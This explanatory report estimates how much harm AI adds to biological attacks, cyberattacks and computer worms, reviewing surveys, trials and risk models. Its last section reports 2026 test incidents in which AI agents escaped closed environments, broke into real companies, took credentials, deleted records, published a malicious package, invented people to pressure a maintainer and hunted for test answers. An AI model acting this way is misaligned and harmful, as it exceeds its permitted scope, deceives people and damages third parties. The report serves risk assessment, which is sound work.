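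AI multiplies the risk by five in one estimate and by seven in the other, but these results don't independently confirm each other, because the estimates share some evidence and forecasters. Righetti used this survey as evidence for several of his parameters, and he recruited his five superforecasters from among its participants.

The survey's answers are also a little odd. When the experts supposed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median risk was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for success on the written test. Real success in a laboratory ought to be much more alarming than good answers on paper. The experts may have had trouble telling such scenarios apart, or may have expected a model that passed the test to have other dangerous abilities. A forecaster asked to suppose that AI does well on a test by early 2026 can infer that AI is advancing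 quickly in general, and may raise the estimate for reasons unrelated to the ability tested.

In the survey's scenario where AI helps half of all non-experts, mitigations reduce the median risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline. For the lower figure, the experts assumed that AI companies would keep their frontier models' weights private and protect the models against "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), and that major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

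AI companies cannot take credit for the whole of this fall, because screening DNA orders is not a safeguard on a model. The same total could arise in very different ways. If the measures on models cut the risk by 20% and screening cut the remainder by 60%, the result would be 0.4%:

1.25% × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.4%

Swapping the two percentages gives the same answer. Screening would also hinder attackers who never use AI, so part of the fall may come from the 0.3% that existed already. Estimating what AI companies' own safeguards achieve would require a forecast with those safeguards but without the new screening law. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include one.

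### The sceptics and the first trials

These forecasts all assume that AI will pass some test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), written after the first experiments had appeared, argued that the evidence did not support the popular alarm. It examined four studies in which people used language models to plan a hypothetical biological attack.

The earliest study concluded that chatbots could put dangerous pathogens within reach of people with little training, but it had no comparison group. The think tank RAND included one, giving some teams only the internet and others a language model as well. Its 45 participants produced plans of similar quality with and without the model. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and found no statistically significant benefit either. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but gave few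 details. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three later studies, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues' more lasting objection was that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker must also obtain materials, acquire practical skills, make the agent and release it, and none of these studies tested whether better information leads to success at the later stages. Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to analyse the whole process and to study the link between information and physical harm.

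The early trials were weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. In a small trial, a result that is not statistically significant is compatible with a moderate effect. In OpenAI's study, the experts who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher. RAND's participants used models that sometimes refused to help them, so their results partly reflect safeguards that this estimate is meant to exclude. OpenAI gave its participants a research version that answered risky questions directly, which is much closer to a model without safeguards.

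All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Peppin and colleagues did not claim that future ones would be harmless. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on the written test, years before most of the surveyed experts expected any model to do so. This result weakens the part of the sceptical case that rested on what models knew, but not the objection about the rest of the chain, since this test was also on paper.

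### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that objection comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together represent the kind of work involved in making a virus. Some participants could use the internet and leading language models, while the others could use only the internet.

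Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, the trial's main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or about four people compared with five. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks.

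The difference between four successes and five is too small to show whether AI slightly helped or slightly hurt. The trial is more informative about Righetti's scenario, which requires AI to raise completion by 10 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not reach his threshold, although the trial differed from the one he specified, in which STEM graduates have three months and up to $100,000 to spend.

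In his model, if AI multiplied the overall laboratory success of STEM graduates and less educated people by the trial's 1.4, and nothing else changed, the yearly probability would rise from 0.17% to 0.19%. If an attack required five successive stages and AI multiplied success at each by 1.4, the overall multiplier would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, and the probability would reach 0.4%. The completion rates show no sign of such compounding, but with so few successes it could easily have gone undetected.

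The trial also gives reason to doubt that written tests can substitute for laboratory work. Models of the same generation could match specialists on virology questions, but had no visible effect on how many novices completed the workflow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written tasks as those without. They still scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not making full use of the models' answers. In a laboratory, novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Another laboratory trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), found some improvement among its ten novices, but was far too small to be conclusive.

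No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so the novice trial is the best measurement available. But it tested models that are now more than a year old, and later models may be better at guiding a beginner.

### Experts with stronger models

More recent evidence comes mainly from developers and concerns people who already have training. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Its 2026 system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that experts planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plan was not fully workable.

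People with biology doctorates account for most of the probability in Righetti's baseline, so even a modest improvement in their abilities would raise it. Doubling their laboratory success from 20% to 40%, with no change for anyone else, raises the yearly probability from 0.17% to 0.29%. This is a much smaller increase than in his full scenario, but it could come sooner, because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack. Nobody appears to have tested in a laboratory whether AI improves experts' success.

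Anthropic's clearest statement about a model without safeguards, in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both conclusions can be true, since a model might help a capable team carry out a known method faster without enabling the team to create something new.

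Righetti's model excludes well-resourced groups, so his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths does not include any additional harm that AI could help them cause. Estimating that harm would require different values for almost every parameter, because there are far fewer such groups than lone attackers, they are more likely to succeed without AI, and their motives may be quite different.

### Where the disagreement lies

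Righetti's model is largely the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues called for. Both sides accept that AI models know a great deal of biology and that very few people want to start an epidemic. In the model's terms, they disagree about *L*, and in particular about how much AI can raise the laboratory success of people without specialist training.

Experts disagreed about this parameter even without considering AI. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. His 1% estimate for STEM graduates is a compromise. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance for novices between 0 and 5%.

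The harm AI might add depends in large part on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti assumes that roughly half of them give up each time the effort required doubles, so only 8% of those willing to spend a month would carry on for a year. In the survey's median forecasts, 63% of the successes among STEM graduates come from people who persist for at least a year. AI could therefore help the most determined novices a good deal without changing the total much. To produce the 10-point gain in his scenario, it would have to make success possible for people who now give up after three to six months.

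Repeating the novice trial with current models and no refusals could narrow the range for *L* considerably, but the trial would need to be large. If 1% of people succeed without AI and 11% with it, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce about five or six successes with AI and probably none or one without it, which is barely enough to be confident of even that large an effect.

Such a trial would not measure *R*, the least certain number in the model. Righetti's interval for STEM graduates spans a factor of 100. He based his estimate partly on comparisons with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and partly on the few known cases in which someone with a STEM degree might have chosen a contagious agent if it had been feasible. Public records may miss most relevant attempts. They show about one incident every three years in the United States involving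 ricin, a poison that does not spread between people, but some specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Governments that keep unpublished records of foiled plots could improve the estimate of *R* more than any AI company could.

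## How much harm might cyberattacks add?

Nobody has caused an epidemic in the way Righetti describes, but criminals break into computer systems every day. An estimate of cyber harm can therefore start from real losses, even if the records are incomplete. Two published estimates do this in very different ways. One covers nine kinds of attack, several of them common, while the other covers a kind that has caused a billion dollars of damage only twice since 2009.

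### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine scenarios. The table shows whether expected yearly losses rose or fell when the attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected losses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Phishing and fake business emails | Up (largest increase) |
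| Individual professionals | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Up |
| Individual professionals | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals | Up |
| Criminal groups | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Up |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against small companies | Up |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
| States with strong cyber forces | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up |
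| States with strong cyber forces | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Down |

The full study compares three conditions. In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task. In the second, they have the AI of autumn 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. In the third, they have AI that reliably solves every task in both sets. For most scenarios, the estimated losses were much higher still in the third condition. For example, the AI of 2025 could offer little help with the sophisticated exploits needed to attack large infrastructure sites, but an AI that reliably solved every BountyBench task could probably help more.

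Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either by getting round a company's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. To allow for safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets access. This probability should be applied only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose that attacks cost $200 million a year without AI and $400 million with it, and that safeguards keep half the attackers from using it. The expected loss is then about $300 million. Halving the whole $400 million would give $200 million, which wrongly implies that AI adds no harm once safeguards are in place.

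### More attacks, better attacks and bigger victims

AI can increase losses in several ways, and Murray and colleagues give two of them a formula. Efficacy uplift is the change in an attack's chance of success:

efficacy uplift = *P*(success with AI) / *P*(success without AI)

Volume uplift is the change in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

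If the damage per successful attack stays the same, expected losses are proportional to the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In the data-theft scenario, AI did not improve the chance of success, but it produced one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, so total losses still rose. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of success fell by 10% and the number of attacks doubled, losses would rise by 80% (0.9 × 2 = 1.8).

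The third kind, target uplift, means attackers can move on to larger and better-defended victims. It has no formula, but Murray and colleagues looked for it by modelling the same attack on small and large targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, where AI drew more groups into attacking small companies but hardly any more into attacking large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed, because AI attracted more attackers to large sites than to small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large sites.

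No single factor explained most of the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because an attacker who tries more often is more likely to attract police attention.

The phishing result needs particular caution. It is the study's largest increase for the AI of 2025, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In effect, they had to infer how well an AI deceives people from how well it solves hacking puzzles.

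### Why two of the estimates fell

Murray and colleagues give two reasons why unrestricted access to AI would reduce the harm from espionage and from ransomware against large companies, which seems odd. The first is that the AI tools of the time might have slowed attackers down or misled them. Small effects of this kind can compound because the model multiplies its factors together. If AI lowered each of four factors by 5%, expected harm would fall by 19%. But a skilled team can stop using a tool that gets in its way, so this explains a temporary reduction in harm better than a lasting one.

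The other reason is a side effect of how the estimators set their ranges. Human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, which were a language model playing the part of specialists. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very large values. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean.

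An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the baseline damage from an attack is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million. Under the PERT formula that SaferAI uses for losses, the mean is

(1 + 4 × 2 + 15) / 6 = $4 million

An estimator then decides that AI would make the attack somewhat worse, and gives a minimum of $1.5 million, a most likely value of $2.5 million and a maximum of $3.5 million. The mean is now

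(1.5 + 4 × 2.5 + 3.5) / 6 = $2.5 million

The most likely damage has risen by a quarter, but the model's estimate has fallen by more than a third. The same problem could also have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn readers not to treat them as forecasts or base decisions on the exact figures. They think the results may still help readers compare risks and see the direction of change. That is reasonable for the larger increases, but the two decreases show that the direction can also be wrong.

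### Two worms in 2017

None of the nine scenarios covers computer worms, malicious programs that spread from one machine to another by themselves. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI might add to the danger from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Their study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, relies mainly on evidence from two attacks in 2017.

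In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea and Russia had used them in worms. North Korea's WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected some 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a security researcher noticed that it kept checking for an unregistered web address. He registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Russia's NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, wiped whole disks. It infected around 660,000 computers, about a quarter of them outside Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data because of accounting software on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation.

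The cost of even these famous attacks is uncertain. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The true cost could be higher or lower, because the total leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies but doesn't subtract sales that moved to competitors. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy, gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion for WannaCry, although they think WannaCry might have cost up to $4 billion.

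Both worms could have been much worse. Before the researcher stopped it, WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours. If it had kept doubling for another 12 hours and no computer had been patched, it would have reached about 248 million machines, and at the same cost per machine the damage would have been $2.2 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure as far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as owners disconnect theirs. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work.

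They give more weight to a set of scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm infects tens of millions of computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Allowing for better security since 2017, they assume that a major worm today would cost between $10 billion and $150 billion. (When they calculate with the survey answers described below, they use a lower limit of $1 billion.)

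### The missing ability

Halstead and Righetti argue that most people who would like to release such a worm lack one ability, which is to find and exploit a very serious flaw in popular software. The worm needs what they call an "elite exploit", which works over a network without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and is effective against more than ten million systems. An elite exploit probably costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, far more than an individual hacker can usually spend.

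The 2017 leak was close to a natural experiment, because it gave attackers the part they had been missing and two destructive worms soon followed. Earlier attacks suggest that many people would be willing to release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even tens of millions of computers.

The leak is also evidence against this view. The tools were free to anyone, but no individual hacker or criminal group used them for a major worm. Perhaps fewer people wanted to than the earlier history suggests, or the rest of the work of building a worm is harder than it looks. Halstead and Righetti reply that patches would have closed the opportunity within about three months, which may have been too short for less skilled attackers. Even so, they think an individual professional who already had an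 elite exploit would have only a 1–20% chance of being able to build a working worm within a year, and a criminal group a 5–60% chance.

Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, the yearly probability of an attack is

*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

and the expected damage from the first major attack is

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅)] × damage

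The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks. The model stops at the first attack because nobody knows whether that attack would frighten people into improving their security or inspire imitators.

Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 1% for criminal groups, 4% for mid-level states, 5% for leading states and zero for everyone else, and that a worm would cause $30 billion in damage. The combined probability of an attack is 9.7%, and the expected damage is $2.9 billion a year. If an AI model gives individual professionals a 5% probability and raises criminal groups and mid-level states to 8% each, the combined probability rises to 23.6% and the expected damage to $7.1 billion a year. The marginal risk is therefore $4.2 billion a year.

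The model has a weakness where AI would matter most. It multiplies willingness, the probability that at least one member of a class would attack if able, by capability, the probability that a randomly chosen member is able. This works if everyone in a class has the same ability, which Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity. But if ten hackers are certainly willing and each independently has a 5% chance of being able, the model gives a 5% probability of attack, while the chance that at least one is able is 40%. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, so the error could be large. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

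### A survey of about twenty people

Halstead and Righetti estimate the effect of AI by supposing that a study at the end of 2025 finds that, with frontier AI, a quarter of individual professional hackers can develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume by default that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti then ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, choosing participants partly because they were easy to reach. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. A second round in December and January again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts, so the "median expert" estimate in that round falls between the second and third of four answers. Everyone received a 16-page summary of the threat, without Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities.

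In the risk model, the AI increases expected damage from the first major worm by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% intervals span a factor of 10 to 100. Participants also estimated the risk directly, without the model. Under the AI condition, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

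These totals are higher than the model's, partly because they include every worm in the year and not just the first. They are also high compared with past damage. If a fivefold increase brings expected damage to at least $10 billion a year, the participants' baseline must be at least $2 billion. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or around $650 million a year over 2009 to 2025. The record alone does not support the participants' baseline, but they may be right, since seventeen years is a short time to observe such rare events.

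The median answers mostly agree on the size of the risk to within a factor of ten, but there is much less agreement about its causes, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

### Why average losses and extreme losses need separate models

Worms are better treated separately than added to SaferAI's list as a tenth scenario, because two very different risks can have the same expected loss. Suppose ransomware groups carry out 2,500 successful attacks a year at $2 million each, and there is also a 5% chance each year of a worm that costs $100 billion. Both cost $5 billion a year on average. If the ransomware attacks are independent, they will cost close to $5 billion every year, while the worm will cost nothing in most years and $100 billion in about one year out of twenty. An insurer with $10 billion in reserves could survive any likely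 year of ransomware, but the worm would bankrupt it.

The two risks also require different evidence. A few years of records are enough to estimate the ransomware losses fairly well. But there is a 60% chance that ten years would pass without a worm, and an analyst who looked only at losses from those years would conclude that worms cost nothing. A better estimate requires studying how a worm spreads and what would stop it. Averaging over many victims doesn't solve the problem, because the same flaw can expose millions of them at once.

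SaferAI recommends separate models for extreme losses, partly because Murray and colleagues doubt that people can intuitively allow for rare disasters when estimating an average. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed some amount. The GovAI survey provides such an estimate by asking directly about a worm that causes $10 billion in losses.

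AI progress may also affect the two risks differently. Small improvements at many stages can make common attacks more damaging, and a company would need many tests to track them. If Halstead and Righetti are right about the missing ability, the danger from worms could increase suddenly when AI acquires it, and a company could check for that ability with one well-designed test. They think their results justify running such a test.

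### When defenders have the same AI

Software companies and security teams can also use AI to find flaws. SaferAI's models leave this out because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The marginal-risk formula in the worm model also assumes no benefit to defenders, although people who gave direct estimates could include one. A model that includes only attackers cannot show that a release would make computers safer overall, even if it would.

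Halstead and Righetti discuss the balance between attackers and defenders separately and expect it to change over time. AI helps both sides find flaws. It also helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it does much less to get patches installed, which depends on millions of users and administrators. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

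A simplified example shows why installation speed matters so much. Suppose that users install a patch at a steady rate and finish after 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to study the patch and write an exploit, half the computers are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If AI reduces this to three days, 95% are still vulnerable. Writing patches faster would not help, because the patch is already out. To bring the share back to half, users would have to finish installing it in six days instead of 60.

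Administrators can install patches quickly when they have an unusually strong reason to hurry. In 2021, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers, administrators patched 80% of the servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days. For widely used software, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patch installations happen within two weeks to three months. They expect a release of more capable AI to increase the risk from worms during roughly this period. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit as companies replace old software with new versions that they have checked with AI before release. In the long term, the release could either increase or reduce the risk.

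Fixing flaws also helps more against common attacks than against worms. Suppose attackers find ten serious flaws in a year, and defenders have a 40% chance of fixing each one in time, independently of the others. Attackers would lose four of the ten on average, which could prevent a lot of ransomware. But a worm needs only one unfixed flaw, and the chance that defenders fix all ten is about 1 in 10,000. Defenders would do much better if AI led both sides to the same flaws. This could happen if both sides use similar models, but different models and instructions may lead them to different flaws.

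One way to help defenders is to give them the AI first. Survey participants were asked about a four-month head start, in which vetted defenders could use the unrestricted model before its developer published the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected this to reduce the risk compared with immediate publication, but they disagreed about how much. Several participants doubted that four months would be enough.

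### How far the estimates have aged

SaferAI's "best AI" dates from October 2025. Models were already improving quickly on the study's benchmarks, with scores on Cybench rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. The study's second condition is now out of date, and the third is probably a better guide to the strongest current models. But the third condition is not an upper limit, since a model that solves every task in both benchmarks can still improve.

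The worm survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. At the time, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. According to Halstead and Righetti, Mythos was far better at producing working exploits. The median expert in their survey expected AI to meet the condition about elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

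This makes it much more urgent to know whether AI meets the condition, though it does not refute the estimate of what would happen if it did. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met the condition yet, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version with no safeguards would meet it. The second point is the one that matters for an estimate of harm without safeguards. Public access to an unprotected version affects the current danger, but the developer already has the model and could test it against the condition today.

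Newer research raises the possibility that worms don't need an elite exploit at all. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that uses AI to adapt as it spreads. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), the researchers believe such a worm could target any known flaw, and their prototype spread across a test network without human help. If a worm could choose a different known flaw for each machine, its author would no longer need one flaw shared by ten million systems, and prompt patching would become even more valuable. A test network is much easier to attack than the internet, where security software monitors for unusual traffic and owners can disconnect their machines. But if adaptive worms work outside the laboratory, Halstead and Righetti's GovAI estimate leaves out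 an important part of the risk, because it excludes worms that can rewrite their own code after release.

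## What has happened when systems ran with safeguards off or weak?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several real organisations during tests run by the agents' developers. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites.) Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone outside the tests, so these incidents differ from the criminal misuse in the SaferAI and GovAI estimates. They are still relevant to estimating harm without safeguards because the testers had switched some of the safeguards off.

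Most safeguards that rely on training were still in place. The testers had mainly removed the filters that block hacking, and Anthropic states that its models had kept their safety training. These tests therefore did not meet even the narrowest definition of "without safeguards", which requires removing refusals as well as filters.

### 122 runs of one test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge inside simulated networks 122 times, using agents based on seven models. It left internet access open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure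 the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close and that only an alert human prevented harm in them.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. A standard 95% interval, 4.5% to 14.4%, assumes that the runs were independent and all alike, and they were neither. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

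| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8.2% figure depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, and it isn't the rate of any one of them. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%.

The runs also influenced one another. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so Sol's one positive run might have gone differently if Mythos 5 had not been in the test. Because of this dependence, the 122 runs carry less information than 122 independent runs would. If they carried only as much as 61 independent runs, for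 example, the interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

AISI later ran a similar test entirely in simulation, where nothing could reach real people. On 28 September, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach victims through software they rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

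### Break-ins at real companies

The best-known incident happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents escaped their closed environment and looked for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. OpenAI also reports that they took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account as well.

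The damage was far less than that access allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and confirmed that the software the company distributes was clean. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. Neither company's report says how much this cost.

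OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which the company's models entered the systems of three organisations. The models were told to hack a fictional target and were falsely told that they had no internet access. The table includes details from a later assessment by Anthropic.

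| Model | Organisation entered | Known damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials taken, user data downloaded in bulk, records deleted | The model never stopped on the grounds that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company | Credentials taken and used to enter a live database | The session ran out of time |
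| Internal research model | A company with an application open to the internet | Unauthorised entry | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the registry removed it about an hour later. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. This was partly luck, since anyone could have downloaded the package during that hour.

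OpenAI had a similar incident with the same testing company, Irregular. Its model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, and Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are not independent evidence about AI models, because both companies' tests had been wrongly connected to the internet in the same supplier's environment.

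All this damage is a poor guide to what criminals would do with the same abilities. The agents were trying to finish a test and had no use for a ransom, but an extortionist with the same access to Hugging Face could have demanded one. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of the harm per successful attack in SaferAI's formula, but better evidence of the probability of success, because the agents got past the defences of a technology company with its own security team. Fortune (2026) counts about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, but failed attempts are little burden to an automated attacker.

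### Multiplying by a million

Applying AISI's 8.2% rate directly to real-world use gives a badly wrong estimate. If people started a million agent sessions in a week, the rate would imply 82,000 sessions with unsanctioned actions against real people, but AISI reports no clear sign of such activity outside testing.

The error is to treat every session as a copy of the test. If sessions come in several kinds, and kind *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the total and has a rate *r*ᵢ, then

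overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

AISI measured *r* for one unusual kind of session. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million sessions resemble its test. Those 1,000 would produce 82 cases. The other 999,000 would add about 10 cases if their rate were 1 in 100,000, but 999 if it were 1 in 1,000. The total depends mostly on the rate in these other sessions, which the test does not help estimate.

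The choice of tasks has a surprisingly strong effect. In ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems that OpenAI was using when its agents escaped, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's internal tests, and some may be impossible. The agents had set up an improvised message board to help one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

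(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

AISI's challenge had a similar flaw in some runs, where a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

An agent's behavior also depends on what it has been told it may do. AISI had named the systems the agents could attack but hadn't told them what they could do on the open internet. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never when there was no reminder. An office worker's agent might have clearer limits than AISI's agents had,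 or much vaguer ones.

Public products normally have protections besides filters, including the software and instructions that a model runs with. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex. The same reduction would turn the 82 cases in the invented example into fewer than one, but nobody knows whether it would apply there, since OpenAI measured it on different tasks.

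Dependence makes even the counting ambiguous. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. That is a rate of 58% if each agent is a case. If the attack is the case, it happened once. (OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so earlier activity by the agents is outside their count.)

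The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate, as it did in Anthropic's search for test runs that had entered real systems. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six, or one in about 23,500. AISI's rate is more than 1,900 times higher. The two do not conflict, because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model *could* have obtained it. Anthropic then discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, found a fourth incident among them, and widened the search to 481 million. The total is now seven runs, or one in about 69 million. Most of that collection has nothing to do with hacking, so this figure, like the first, is not a rate for public use.

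The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but not strong evidence. Even if those four were a random sample, a search that misses about half of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Two of the organisations Anthropic's models had entered didn't notice until Anthropic told them, so counts that depend on victims coming forward will be lower still.

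### Five rates for one model

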